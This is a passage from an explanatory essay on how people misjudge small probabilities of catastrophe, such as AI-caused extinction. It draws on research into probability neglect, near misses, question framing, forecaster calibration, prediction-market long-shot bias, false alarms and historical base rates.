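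*LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) summarizes research in which people became less sensitive to a rare event after it occurred. Their sensitivity was lowest about three rounds later, then rose to a peak 12 to 15 rounds after the event. Gamblers who think a second loss can't come so soon would show the same initial drop.

The dispute about small samples hardly matters for an event that has never happened, because nobody has observed one. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Exploring Mind* sorts people by whether they know a risk from description, experience, both or neither. Nobody has experienced human extinction, but many people who read a warning about AI also use chatbots every day without harm. The experiments suggest that this experience will make the warning less persuasive. However, harmless chatbot use is weak evidence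 about Hubinger's claim, which concerns systems that don't yet exist.

### When the outcome crowds out the odds

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a different mistake in *Probability Neglect* (2002). He argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotion, people respond to the outcome and pay little attention to its odds. Overweighting leads people to treat a 10% chance as something like 17%, while probability neglect leads them to react in nearly the same way to 1% and 10%.

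In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock.

| Outcome to avoid | Typical payment at a 1% chance | Typical payment at a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance rose 99-fold, the amount people would pay rose 18-fold to avoid losing money but less than 1.5-fold to avoid an electric shock. Prizes showed a similar pattern. When either prize was certain, 70% of students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favorite film star, but when the chance of either was only 1%, 65% preferred the kiss.

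These were imaginary choices, and emotion may not explain them. Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov argued in 2010 that people can easily multiply $20 by 1%, but can't do the same with a shock because it has no dollar value. If so, people will be less sensitive to the odds of any outcome without a price, even a dull one. Either way, a listener who imagines everyone dying may feel equally alarmed by a 1% estimate and a 20% one, and a listener who imagines AI curing cancer may be equally unmoved by both. Rabi avoided this mistake when he told Fermi that 10% is not remote if people may die of it, because his objection depended on the number and might not have applied to one in a billion.

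### Near misses

People can also draw the wrong lesson from surviving a risk. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people, including NASA staff, to judge the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or survived a serious problem by luck. People rated the manager about as well when the mission survived by luck as when it succeeded, and worse when it failed.

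Foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank on many flights, and because the shuttles returned safely, NASA managers mistakenly came to treat the foam loss as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam broke a hole in *Columbia*'s wing, and the seven astronauts aboard died when the shuttle broke apart on its way back to Earth.

People often find a near miss reassuring because nothing broke, and overlook the evidence that something almost did. Suppose one machine fails on 10% of its runs and another on 1%, and each has five near misses for every failure. Near misses then happen on 50% of the first machine's runs and 5% of the second's. If someone doesn't know which machine is running, a near miss is evidence that it's the more dangerous one, by a ratio of ten to one. A run with neither a near miss nor a failure is evidence that it's the safer one.

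The way people describe a near miss affects which evidence they notice. Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that people grew more cautious when a near miss showed how disaster had almost happened, and less cautious when it looked like a disaster avoided. People see less need for insurance after a storm leaves their house standing, but more if the storm dropped a tree on the neighbor's car. Similarly, when an AI system tries something dangerous and fails, the failure is reassuring if a safeguard worked as designed, but much less so if the system happened to make an error.

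### Five percent or 1 in 15 million

All of these experiments used risks that had known odds or that researchers had invented. Nobody knows the probability of human extinction, and how the question is asked can change people's estimates by a factor of several hundred thousand.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether the way it asked a question would change people's answers, and the size of the effect surprised its staff. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, estimated threats to humanity. For comparison, it put some of the questions to 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Williams, who wrote about the survey with the institute. Asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and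 2% for extinction caused by AI.

The institute then gave people in the same sample a new version. It showed them ten events with their probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Change |
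|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

With a population of eight billion, the first estimate of human extinction implies an expected loss of 400 million lives, and the second about 530. A government that believed the first estimate would treat extinction as an emergency, but if it believed the second, it would spend more on road safety than on preventing extinction.

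The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The format could have mattered because people asked for a percentage tend to pick a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1%. The "1 in X" format has no such minimum, and people usually see it used for rare events such as winning the lottery or being struck by lightning. The examples could also have acted as anchors, numbers that pull an estimate toward them whether or not they are relevant. Separating the two effects would take four groups, so that each format is tested with and without the examples, but the institute had tried only two of these combinations. The graduates were also answering for the second time, which might have changed their minds by itself.

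Another test suggests that anchoring is at least part of the cause. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *#200*, research director Ezra Karger says the institute repeated the survey without the least likely examples. Several people then chose the lowest probability still on the list. Karger thinks they may have no sense of the difference between one in a million and one in a billion, or they may be using whatever number is lowest to say that the risk is very small.

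High estimates can be just as rough. Karger recalls that when a journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the chance that AI causes extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and then gave about 15%. When Williams's graduates had to name a date for extinction, their median answer was the year 2500. If that means a 50% chance of extinction by then, a constant yearly risk would give about 11% by 2100. This third format gives a result far closer to the 5% than to the 1 in 15 million, although few people giving a date would have done that calculation.

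Karger said that the institute hadn't tried the second version on specialists or superforecasters. Their answers would probably change less, since many had thought about the question before and superforecasters work with probabilities often. But specialists have anchors too, since the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them 5%. The specialists' median for extinction by AI was 3%. If the new wording divided that median by 600, a thousandth of the factor for the public, it would become 1 in 20,000.

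We can't tell from the survey which of the public's answers is better. Researchers could test ways of asking on rare events with known rates, as Karger did with his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. She first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. The comparison improved her estimate, though one person's guess proves little. In an early experiment with a few hundred forecasters, led by Pavel Atanasov, some ways of asking also produced more accurate answers, but Karger wasn't sure the result would hold.

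Breaking a risk into parts can also mislead people. In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) studied the finding that people judge an outcome less likely after seeing the small probability of each route to it. A small group who gave extremely low answers accounted for much of the effect. A reader who sees 500 takeover stories, each with a 0.02% chance, may therefore be reassured, although the chances add up to 10%.

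### Checking a number

Describing probabilities in words makes these problems worse, as Fermi and Rabi found with "remote". Mandel and Irwin (2023) tested 1,202 people and found that they distinguished low probabilities from high ones better when they saw numbers, with or without words, than when they saw words alone.

Someone forming an estimate can write it as a percentage and, a day later, as "1 in" some number. A person who writes 2% and then 1 in 30 million has contradicted themselves. Averaging the two won't help, because the ordinary average is 1% and the geometric mean is about 1 in 39,000. That person doesn't yet have an estimate and needs outside evidence. If the two answers differ by a factor of two or three, the format probably isn't driving them.

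Comparisons help if they include common risks as well as rare ones. A reader of Morris's post suggested choosing the order of magnitude first, for example between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, and then narrowing it down. The known risk should also cover the same period as the risk being judged. An American man of 55 has roughly a 10% chance of dying before he is 65. Many men his age buy life insurance, even though most will reach 65. If Hubinger's lower bound is right, AI would nearly double that man's risk of dying over the next decade, and his grandchildren would also face a 10% risk from AI.

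People respond differently to the same risk depending on the period it covers, so the period needs to be stated. In 1978 Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein told some people that a car trip has about a 1 in 3.5 million chance of killing them. They told others that the chance over a lifetime of 40,000 trips is about 1 in 100. Of those given the lifetime figure, 39% said they would wear seat belts more, compared with 10% of those given the single-trip figure. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1 in 95 a year, which is easy to put off worrying about. If that yearly risk stayed constant for thirty years, the total risk would be 27%.

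## How often long shots and warnings come true

In most large records, outcomes given a 10% chance have happened about 8% to 10% of the time. People can therefore take "10%" almost at face value when it comes from a forecaster with a good record. The records cover rain, elections, horse races and thousands of other questions on which people bet money. They include some large exceptions, and none covers anything like human extinction.

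### Forecasters who keep score

Weather forecasters have one of the best records, because they make a forecast every day and soon learn the result. In 1977 Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler compared several years of rain forecasts in Chicago with the weather that followed, and it rained about as often as the forecasters had predicted. In his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise*, the statistician Nate Silver reported that when the Weather Channel gave rain a 20% chance, it rained only about 5% of the time. Commercial forecasters have had a reason to overstate the chance of rain, because people are more likely to complain about getting soaked without warning than about carrying an umbrella for nothing.

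Elections are much rarer than rainy days, so election forecasters take longer to build a record. Silver reported in 2019 that outcomes his website FiveThirtyEight had given about a 5% chance happened 4% of the time, counting elections and sports together. That is close, but the election forecasts are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because polls that are wrong in one state are usually wrong in neighboring states too. Fifty state forecasts can therefore all miss for the same reason.

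The largest test of forecasts about world events was a series of tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The agency graded forecasters by the Brier score, which on a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gets 0.25. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports an average of 0.189 for untrained people working alone and 0.093 for superforecasters, the top 2%. A few bad misses raised the superforecasters' average well above their median, which was only 0.032, about what someone gets for giving 18% to an event that doesn't happen.

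A Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, so these averages don't show how often the superforecasters' 10% events happened. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2015) gives a hint by rounding 764,448 tournament forecasts and measuring how much accuracy was lost. Rounding to the midpoints of seven equal ranges turns every forecast from 0% to about 14% into 7%. In the figures that Mellers and colleagues give, this made the superforecasters' scores 10.4% worse and the untrained forecasters' scores only 0.5% worse. So the difference between 3% and 12% probably means something from a superforecaster and very little from an untrained forecaster. But the forecasters made these predictions an average of 72 days before the answer was known, while Hubinger's covers ten years.

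### Long shots at the racetrack

Gamblers lose more on long shots than on favorites, a pattern that economists have known of in horse racing since the 1940s and call the favorite–longshot bias. A $1 bet at nine to one pays $10 including the stake, so bettors break even if such horses win 10% of the time. At American tracks, people who bet at around these odds have typically lost 15% to 20% of their money, about the share the track keeps, which means their horses won about 8% of the time. Most of the gap between 8% and 10% comes from the track's cut, so bettors judge nine-to-one shots fairly well.

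Racing odds are much less accurate for extreme long shots. In 2010 Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers reported, from data on millions of starts in American horse races, that bets at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, while bets on favorites lost about 5.5%. A winning $1 bet at 100 to 1 returns $101, so a 61% loss means that such a horse wins about one race in 260, although its odds imply one in 101.

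Gamblers may overestimate small chances, as the decision weights in prospect theory suggest, or they may know the odds and enjoy the hope of a big win. Snowberg and Wolfers compared these explanations using bets on combinations of horses and found that misjudgment fitted the prices better. The distinction matters for using betting odds as forecasts, because if gamblers pay extra for the thrill, the odds on a long shot don't show how likely they think it is to win.

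### Kalshi and Polymarket

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so they usually read a price of 10 cents as a 10% chance. The two largest markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, now have enough trades for economists to check whether that reading is accurate.

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) collected 313,972 prices on Kalshi from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. Contracts costing 10 cents or less lost more than 60% on average after fees, but the line they fitted to the prices implies that a 10-cent contract still won about 8.6% of the time, for a loss of 14% before fees. The cheapest contracts must account for the much larger average loss, because a small error is a large share of a small price. In their example, a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time loses 40%, although its price is only two percentage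 points too high. The overpricing of long shots was weaker in the 2025 data.

On Polymarket, even the direction of the bias depends on how the trades are grouped. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) used 588 million trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. Polymarket groups related markets into events. For example, a presidential election is one event with a separate market for each candidate.

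| What counts equally | Average return on purchases below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% |
| Every market | −6.3% |
| Every event | +4.1% |

Buyers of these long shots lost 19% on average, but that figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. Returns were worse for events with many markets and for events on which people spent the most on long shots. Dividing the average error per contract by the average return shows that buyers paid about 1.2 cents a contract, and that about 1.0% of the contracts paid out. A 19% loss matters to a gambler, but the price overstated the probability by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

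The subject of the bet makes a larger difference. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le 2026) used 292 million trades on both exchanges to fit separate curves for each subject and length of time left before the result. In politics, prices stay too close to 50%, which makes long shots too expensive. The table shows the win rate for a 10-cent contract, calculated from the fitted lines in the two Kalshi studies. Le's figures assume that prices aren't biased toward yes or no.

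| 10-cent contracts on Kalshi | Estimated win rate | Study |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 8.6% | Bürgi and colleagues |
| Politics | 8.3% | Bürgi and colleagues |
| Politics, a week to a month before the result | 1.8% | Le |
| Sports, 6 to 12 hours before | 9.8% | Le |
| Weather, in the last hour | 18% | Le |

The two estimates for politics are far apart, partly because Bürgi and colleagues took at most one price per contract per day, while Le counted every trade. A few huge markets, such as the one on the 2024 presidential election, therefore count for much more in Le's figures, though each had only one result. Le's average curve for politics on Polymarket would put a 10-cent contract's chance of winning at about 5%. Political long shots probably win less often than their prices imply, but nobody can say with any confidence how much less often.

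In weather markets, traders can make the opposite error. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) studied bets on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. In July 2026, bets against outcomes priced at up to 10 cents, placed 30 to 48 hours before the temperature peaked, won 97.8% of the time. They still lost a little money, because each cost about 98 cents and paid a dollar if it won. In the last 12 hours before the peak, traders became too sure of the favorites. Bets against outcomes priced at 75 to 95 cents won only 20.7% of the time but returned about 50% after fees. That result comes from only 184 bets, and the true return could be close to zero.

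Prices for long shots can also be too high when the results are far off, even if nobody misjudges the odds. If a bet that something will happen next year is priced at 5 cents, someone who is sure it won't happen can pay 95 cents to bet against it and make 5 cents, a return of 5.3% for locking up the money for a year. If a savings account pays nearly as much, few people will bother to make the bets that would push the price down.

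### What a few cases can prove

It takes thousands of bets to find errors like these, but people often judge forecasters on a handful of cases. If ten unrelated risks each have a 10% chance of happening, there is a 35% chance that none happens, a 39% chance that exactly one does, and a 26% chance that two or more do, so all these results are consistent with perfect forecasting. Telling a true rate of 8% from a true rate of 10% takes about 900 independent forecasts. With that many, the gap is twice the standard error, the usual measure of how much such a result varies by chance.

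A single case can still favor one forecaster over another, though usually only slightly. Before the 2011 raid on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, President Obama's advisers gave chances from 35% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living there. Friedman and colleagues report that Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director, said 60% and was more cautious because he remembered the agency's mistakes about Iraqi weapons. Bin Laden was there, which favors the official who said 95% over Morell by 1.6 to 1. That ratio is too small to show that Morell had judged the evidence badly.

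People who distrust low estimates can point to AI milestones that forecasters thought unlikely and accidents that engineers thought nearly impossible. These cases deserve attention, but a list of surprises leaves out the unlikely things that didn't happen.

The choice of scoring rule affects how much a forecaster loses by ignoring long shots. If an event has a true probability q and someone forecasts p, the expected Brier score is:

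q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

With q at 10%, a forecast of 10% gets 0.09 on average, and a forecast of zero gets 0.10. Someone who dismisses every such risk therefore does only 0.01 worse than someone who knows the exact odds. The logarithmic score penalizes such dismissals much more heavily. It equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened.

| Forecast for every 10% risk | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
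|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 0.0998 | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.100 | Infinite |

Lower is better in both columns. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% for something that then happens, and no number of correct forecasts can offset it. Friedman and colleagues preferred the Brier score partly because several people in the tournaments had made such forecasts.

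Neither score depends on what the forecast was for, so a missed rain shower and a missed pandemic count equally against a forecaster. In the essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a security guard who hears noises at night that have always turned out to be the wind. He stops checking, and he is right almost every time. A rock with "it's the wind" written on it would be right just as often, and the guard would miss the rare burglar he was hired to catch.

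Alexander's other examples include a doctor who tells every patient that it's nothing and a volcano expert who always says there will be no eruption. They can build excellent reputations, because anyone who sometimes raises the alarm will be wrong more often. Their agreement also reassures people more than it should. If ten experts dismiss every risk by habit, their agreement about a new risk adds no evidence, because they would have said the same if the danger were real. Whether an expert has ever raised an alarm, and how often something was wrong when they did, is a better test than their share of correct answers.

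A warning helps only if it is more likely when the danger is real than when it is not. Someone who raises the alarm every night will raise it whenever there is a burglar, but the alarm won't help anyone tell those nights from the others.

### An asteroid that reached 3%

In February 2025 astronomers estimated a 3.1% chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on December 22, 2032. The asteroid is about 60 meters wide, and Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* compares the energy of an impact to that of several atomic bombs. The asteroid prompted the International Asteroid Warning Network's first threat notice, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. By the end of the month, new observations had ruled out an impact with Earth.

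Well-calculated impact odds usually rise and then fall to almost zero, as these did, although the change looked like a mistake to people following the news. After a few nights of observations, astronomers can only narrow the asteroid's position on the day of the possible impact to a long stretch of space. Suppose that stretch is 1.27 million km long, with every position equally likely, and that Earth, which is about 12,700 km wide, lies somewhere along it. The chance of a hit is then 1%. Better observations shorten the stretch to 410,000 km. If Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3.1%, even though nothing about the asteroid has changed.

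The next observations might narrow the range of possible positions to 100,000 km. About one time in four, Earth will still be inside that range and the chance of impact will rise to 12.7%. Otherwise, it will fall to zero. In the real calculation, some positions are more likely than others, but the pattern is the same.

If a forecaster uses evidence correctly, today's probability is the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so a rise is no reason to expect a further rise. If 100 asteroids each reached a 3.1% chance of hitting Earth, about three would hit and the chance for the other 97 would fall to zero. About a third of asteroids that start at 1% should reach 3%, and most of those will still miss.

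After astronomers ruled out an Earth impact by asteroid 2024 YR4 in 2032, a 4.3% chance remained that it would hit the Moon on the same day. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again, but according to ESA, an international team worked out that the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to see the fading asteroid during two short periods in February 2026. The images, taken on February 18 and 26, cut the uncertainty more than thirtyfold. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* predicts that the asteroid will pass 22,900 km from the Moon's center, give or take 800 km. The Moon's surface is 1,737 km from its center, so the prediction would have to be off by more than 26 times the 800 km margin for the asteroid to hit. NASA announced on March 5, 2026 that there was no chance of an impact, according to The Asteroid News' *JWST Observations Rule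 Out Lunar Impact by 2024 YR4*.

The same rule applies to a person's own estimate for AI. Someone who now gives catastrophe a 10% chance should think it at most 20% likely that their estimate will ever reach 50%, because otherwise their estimate should already be above 10%. They should also expect the estimate to fall most of the time. Several years of reassuring news would be a good reason to lower it, but would not show that 10% had been unreasonable.

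### The search for false alarms

No precautions affected the path of asteroid 2024 YR4, but most warnings concern dangers that people can do something about, which makes them harder to judge. The best-known attempt to count false alarms is Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in a 2013 European Environment Agency report. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases in which critics said that governments had regulated a danger that wasn't real. Of the 88 cases they found, they accepted four as false alarms.

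One was a new strain of swine flu that infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, in January 1976 and killed one of them. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and every earlier new strain had caused a major epidemic. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country, saying "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution." The epidemic never came. About 40 million people got the vaccine before officials suspended the program following reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths.

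The other three were a US label warning that the sweetener saccharin might cause cancer, US regulators' long reluctance to allow irradiated food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease struck again. The disease returned but did much less damage than the year before.

Four out of 88 is under 5%, and Hansen and Tickner conclude that people worry too much about false alarms. The figure can't support that conclusion, because the 88 cases aren't a sample of all warnings. Critics of regulation picked them, and most came from a few books. The definition was also strict, since a case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted and scientists had later become highly confident that there was no danger. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism didn't count because no government had restricted the vaccine, even though the claim had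 frightened many parents out of vaccinating their children.

About a third of the cases turned out to be real dangers, and scientists hadn't settled another third. If all the unsettled cases proved harmless, false alarms would make up nearly 40% of the list. The statistician Louis Anthony Cox also objected to the "real" category in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), a reply to an earlier version of the review. He argued that the review's criteria could label a danger real when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating a disputed statistical link as a proven cause.

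A forecast can also be right about the odds and still look like a false alarm. If the chance of a swine flu epidemic in 1976 was 10%, nine times out of ten the same decision would have ended with an unused vaccine and angry headlines. Hansen and Tickner likewise write that even in hindsight it isn't obvious that Ford was wrong. The better criticism is that the government didn't wait for the virus to reappear before vaccinating people. One of its advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until then, which would have spared the people the vaccine harmed, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The director of the Center for Disease Control and a few committee members reportedly considered it during a break, but thought distribution would take too long once an epidemic had begun.

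### Warnings that people acted on

A warning can fail to come true because people listened to it. Suppose experts give 100 warnings, each with a 10% chance of coming true if nobody acts. About ten disasters would follow. If people take precautions that prevent 80% of them, only two happen. Someone who counts the results will see 98 warnings that came to nothing, of which 90 would have come to nothing anyway and eight did so because of the precautions. In general:

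share of warnings that come true = chance without action × (1 − share prevented)

Counting how many warnings came true can't separate threats that would have been harmless anyway from threats that people prevented. Anyone whose prediction failed can also say that the warning prevented the disaster, so that claim needs its own evidence, such as who acted, when they acted and how that stopped the harm.

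Evidence of this kind exists for the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica, which was worse than the theory had predicted. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the gases, and their levels in the air later fell. A NASA-led team estimated in 2009 that without any limits, two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been gone by 2065. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the limits, but scientists had measured the damage and understood its cause before the limits took effect.

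The biologist Paul Ehrlich has a much weaker claim to have prevented the disaster he predicted. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he declared that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. There were famines in that decade, but none on that scale. Better varieties of wheat and rice are a large part of the reason. Plant breeders had begun that work in the 1940s, and farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting the new wheat when the book came out. Ehrlich had presented mass starvation as practically certain. Someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance puts the probability that it won't happen nine times as high as someone who gives it a 90% chance. One 10% warning that doesn't come true is therefore hardly any reason to distrust the forecaster, whereas a failed prediction as confident as Ehrlich's is a good reason.

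The year 2000 computer bug, or Y2K, is harder to judge. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would have read 2000 as 1900. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, recalls fears of power cuts, lost bank records and planes failing in flight. Organizations around the world spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on repairs. January 1, 2000 passed with only minor problems.

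The Y2K faults were real. According to Gulf Times, 10% of Visa's card machines couldn't handle cards that expired after 1999, and a fault in Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would have stopped them from firing. Engineers found these problems before 2000, so the evidence for them doesn't depend on guesses about what would have happened.

It is less clear that the repairs prevented a catastrophe. South Korea, Russia and many small businesses did little to prepare, and they also avoided catastrophe. In a blog post on Y2K, the economist John Quiggin, who had predicted few critical problems anywhere, described this outcome as "vindication, but no credit". But The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that software companies sent their fixes worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing themselves. That explanation works well for standard software, but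 less well for systems that a company or government had built for its own use.

Some evidence against a catastrophe was available in advance. Three weeks before the deadline, the security researcher Ross Anderson checked the systems of Cambridge University, whose 150 or so departments resemble a collection of small and medium-sized businesses. He subtitled his paper on the findings, *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), "Reasons not to Panic". He also complained that many organizations had spent a fortune on the problem but refused to share what they had found. If they had published their results, people could have separated the faults that threatened lives from those that would have printed the wrong date on an invoice.

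Anyone who gives a probability of disaster should say whether it accounts for what people will do to prevent it. Hubinger's "more than 10%" could be read either way. If it accounts for the efforts companies and governments are likely to make, the danger without those efforts is higher still. If it assumes that nobody does more than they are doing now, a safe decade might mean that people acted on the warning. In that case, to judge whether the estimate had been too high, people in 2036 would need to know which dangerous systems someone had stopped or repaired, and how.

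## Estimating a rate from past catastrophes

The share of warnings that come true depends on who gave them and what people did next, but counting past disasters gives a base rate that doesn't depend on predictions. In 2023 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, found eleven events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of humanity within a decade, which gives about a 2% chance of such an event each year. He put the chance of an event that kills 10% of humanity at about 0.2% a year, or roughly 5% over 25 years.

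The method is to define the event, choose a period, count the events in it, convert the count to a rate and project the rate forward. The definition and the period are matters of judgment, and either can make the estimate several times higher or lower.

### From a list of disasters to a yearly rate

Steinhardt defined his events by the share of people they killed. One percent of humanity was about 5 million people in 1500 and is more than 80 million now. The ten-year limit leaves out slow disasters such as the Atlantic slave trade, which lasted for centuries. He took the death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labor and natural disasters, and left out genocides because they often happened during wars already on the list.

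Counting past events by the harm they would do today is harder. The forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that volcanoes will kill more than a million people in any one of the next ten years. It first guessed that 3 to 10 eruptions in the past 2,000 years would have been deadly enough if they happened now, which gives 1.5% to 5% a decade. It then multiplied the frequency of very large eruptions by the chance that one would hit a big city or disrupt a wide area, which gave only 0.09% to 0.48%. The forecasters decided the right count was probably 0 to 4 eruptions and settled on a range of 0.2% to 2%.

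The choice of period matters because old records are incomplete. Steinhardt's full list has 17 events that killed at least 1% of humanity, and at most six of them fall between the years 1 and 1500. That is at most 0.4% a year, a fifth of the 2% rate since 1500. The world probably didn't become five times as dangerous, because the number of recorded catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s in every category, even famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Steinhardt attributes the jumps to reporting bias, meaning that later disasters were more likely to be recorded. He therefore starts in 1500, but if his list still misses some events from early in that period, the true rate is above 2%.

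Eleven events in 523 years is a rate of 2.1% a year, and adding or removing one event changes it by about 0.2 percentage points. Steinhardt notes that his data include the Taiping Rebellion in China twice, once as a war and once as a famine. Chance adds more uncertainty to the estimate than such details do. If catastrophes happen independently at a steady rate, a count of eleven is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1% to 3.8% a year.

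The formula for repeated risks, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, projects the rate forward.

| Share of humanity killed | One year | Ten years | 25 years | A century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1% | 2% | 18% | 40% | 87% |
| At least 10% | 0.2% | 2% | 5% | 18% |

These projections assume the future resembles the average of the past five centuries. Steinhardt's tests found no clear change in the rate between 1500 and 1900, but there have been far fewer catastrophes since about 1950. He thinks the fall in famines may last, because people now produce and store food better. Famines were 8 of his 17 largest events, so a forecaster who thinks huge famines are over might cut the rate roughly in half. He is less confident about wars. The table also leaves out dangers with no precedent, and Steinhardt adds 10% over 25 years for AI for separate reasons.

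### Why the worst disaster so far is a poor ceiling

Steinhardt found that among events that killed at least 1% of humanity, those ten times as deadly are about a tenth as common. His rate of 0.2% a year for events that kill 10% is based on this pattern. He could hardly have estimated it by counting such events directly, since at that rate only about one would have happened since 1500. The pattern doesn't hold for smaller disasters. It implies a rate of 20% a year for events that kill 0.1% of humanity, but the rate in his list is 8%. Either the lists are missing smaller disasters, or a different curve fits the data better.

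Quantities like this have heavy tails, meaning extreme values are rare but large enough to dominate the total. Human height doesn't have a heavy tail, so nobody is ten times as tall as anyone else. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines Americans whose heights have a heavy tail but still average 1.7 meters. About 180 million would be 17 cm tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who measured a few thousand of these people would have little idea how tall the tallest was.

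The median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, while World War II killed 16.6 million. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) attribute this gap to escalation. In civil wars from 1946 to 2008, the number of deaths was about as likely to rise tenfold from one year to the next as to fall tenfold. Most wars don't grow much, but a few have several large increases in a row, and because the increases multiply, those wars become enormous. Very large civil wars tended to calm down. The researchers did not find this tendency in wars between states, but they had only 22 of these to study.

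Heavy tails make the worst event on record a poor guide to the worst possible one. Suppose the chance that an event is larger than x falls in proportion to 1/xᵃ. If an event breaks the record, the chance that it is at least c times as large as the old record is:

1 / cᵃ

The smaller the exponent a, the heavier the tail. Steinhardt's pattern has an exponent of 1, and Clauset's figures for wars between states imply 0.53. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) reports 0.71 for the yearly death rates of epidemics. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 wars and mass killings since the year 1, and its estimate implies an exponent of 0.67.

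| Type of event | Exponent | Record-breaker is at least twice the old record | At least ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemics | 0.71 | 61% | 19% |
| Wars and mass killings since the year 1 | 0.67 | 63% | 22% |
| Wars between states since 1823 | 0.53 | 69% | 30% |

A disaster can't kill more people than are alive, so these patterns must break down at some point. But World War II, the deadliest event in Cirillo and Taleb's data at about 73 million deaths, killed only about 3% of the people then alive, so a disaster could be many times deadlier before reaching that limit.

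Averages from the past are also too low when the tail is heavy, because most records don't yet contain the worst event that could happen. Cirillo and Taleb corrected for this by fitting a curve to the tail and capping deaths at the world's population. For conflicts that would kill at least 145,000 people if they killed the same share of humanity today, the recorded average was 17.7 million deaths and the corrected average was 36.9 million. The size of the correction depends on the curve's shape beyond any event that has happened, so it is less certain than the direction.

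### Epidemics

Marani and colleagues collected data on 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They stopped there because vaccines and modern treatments changed how later epidemics ended. They measured intensity, the share of the world's population that an epidemic kills per year, and found that its distribution kept the same shape throughout the period, although the number of epidemics varied ninefold from year to year.

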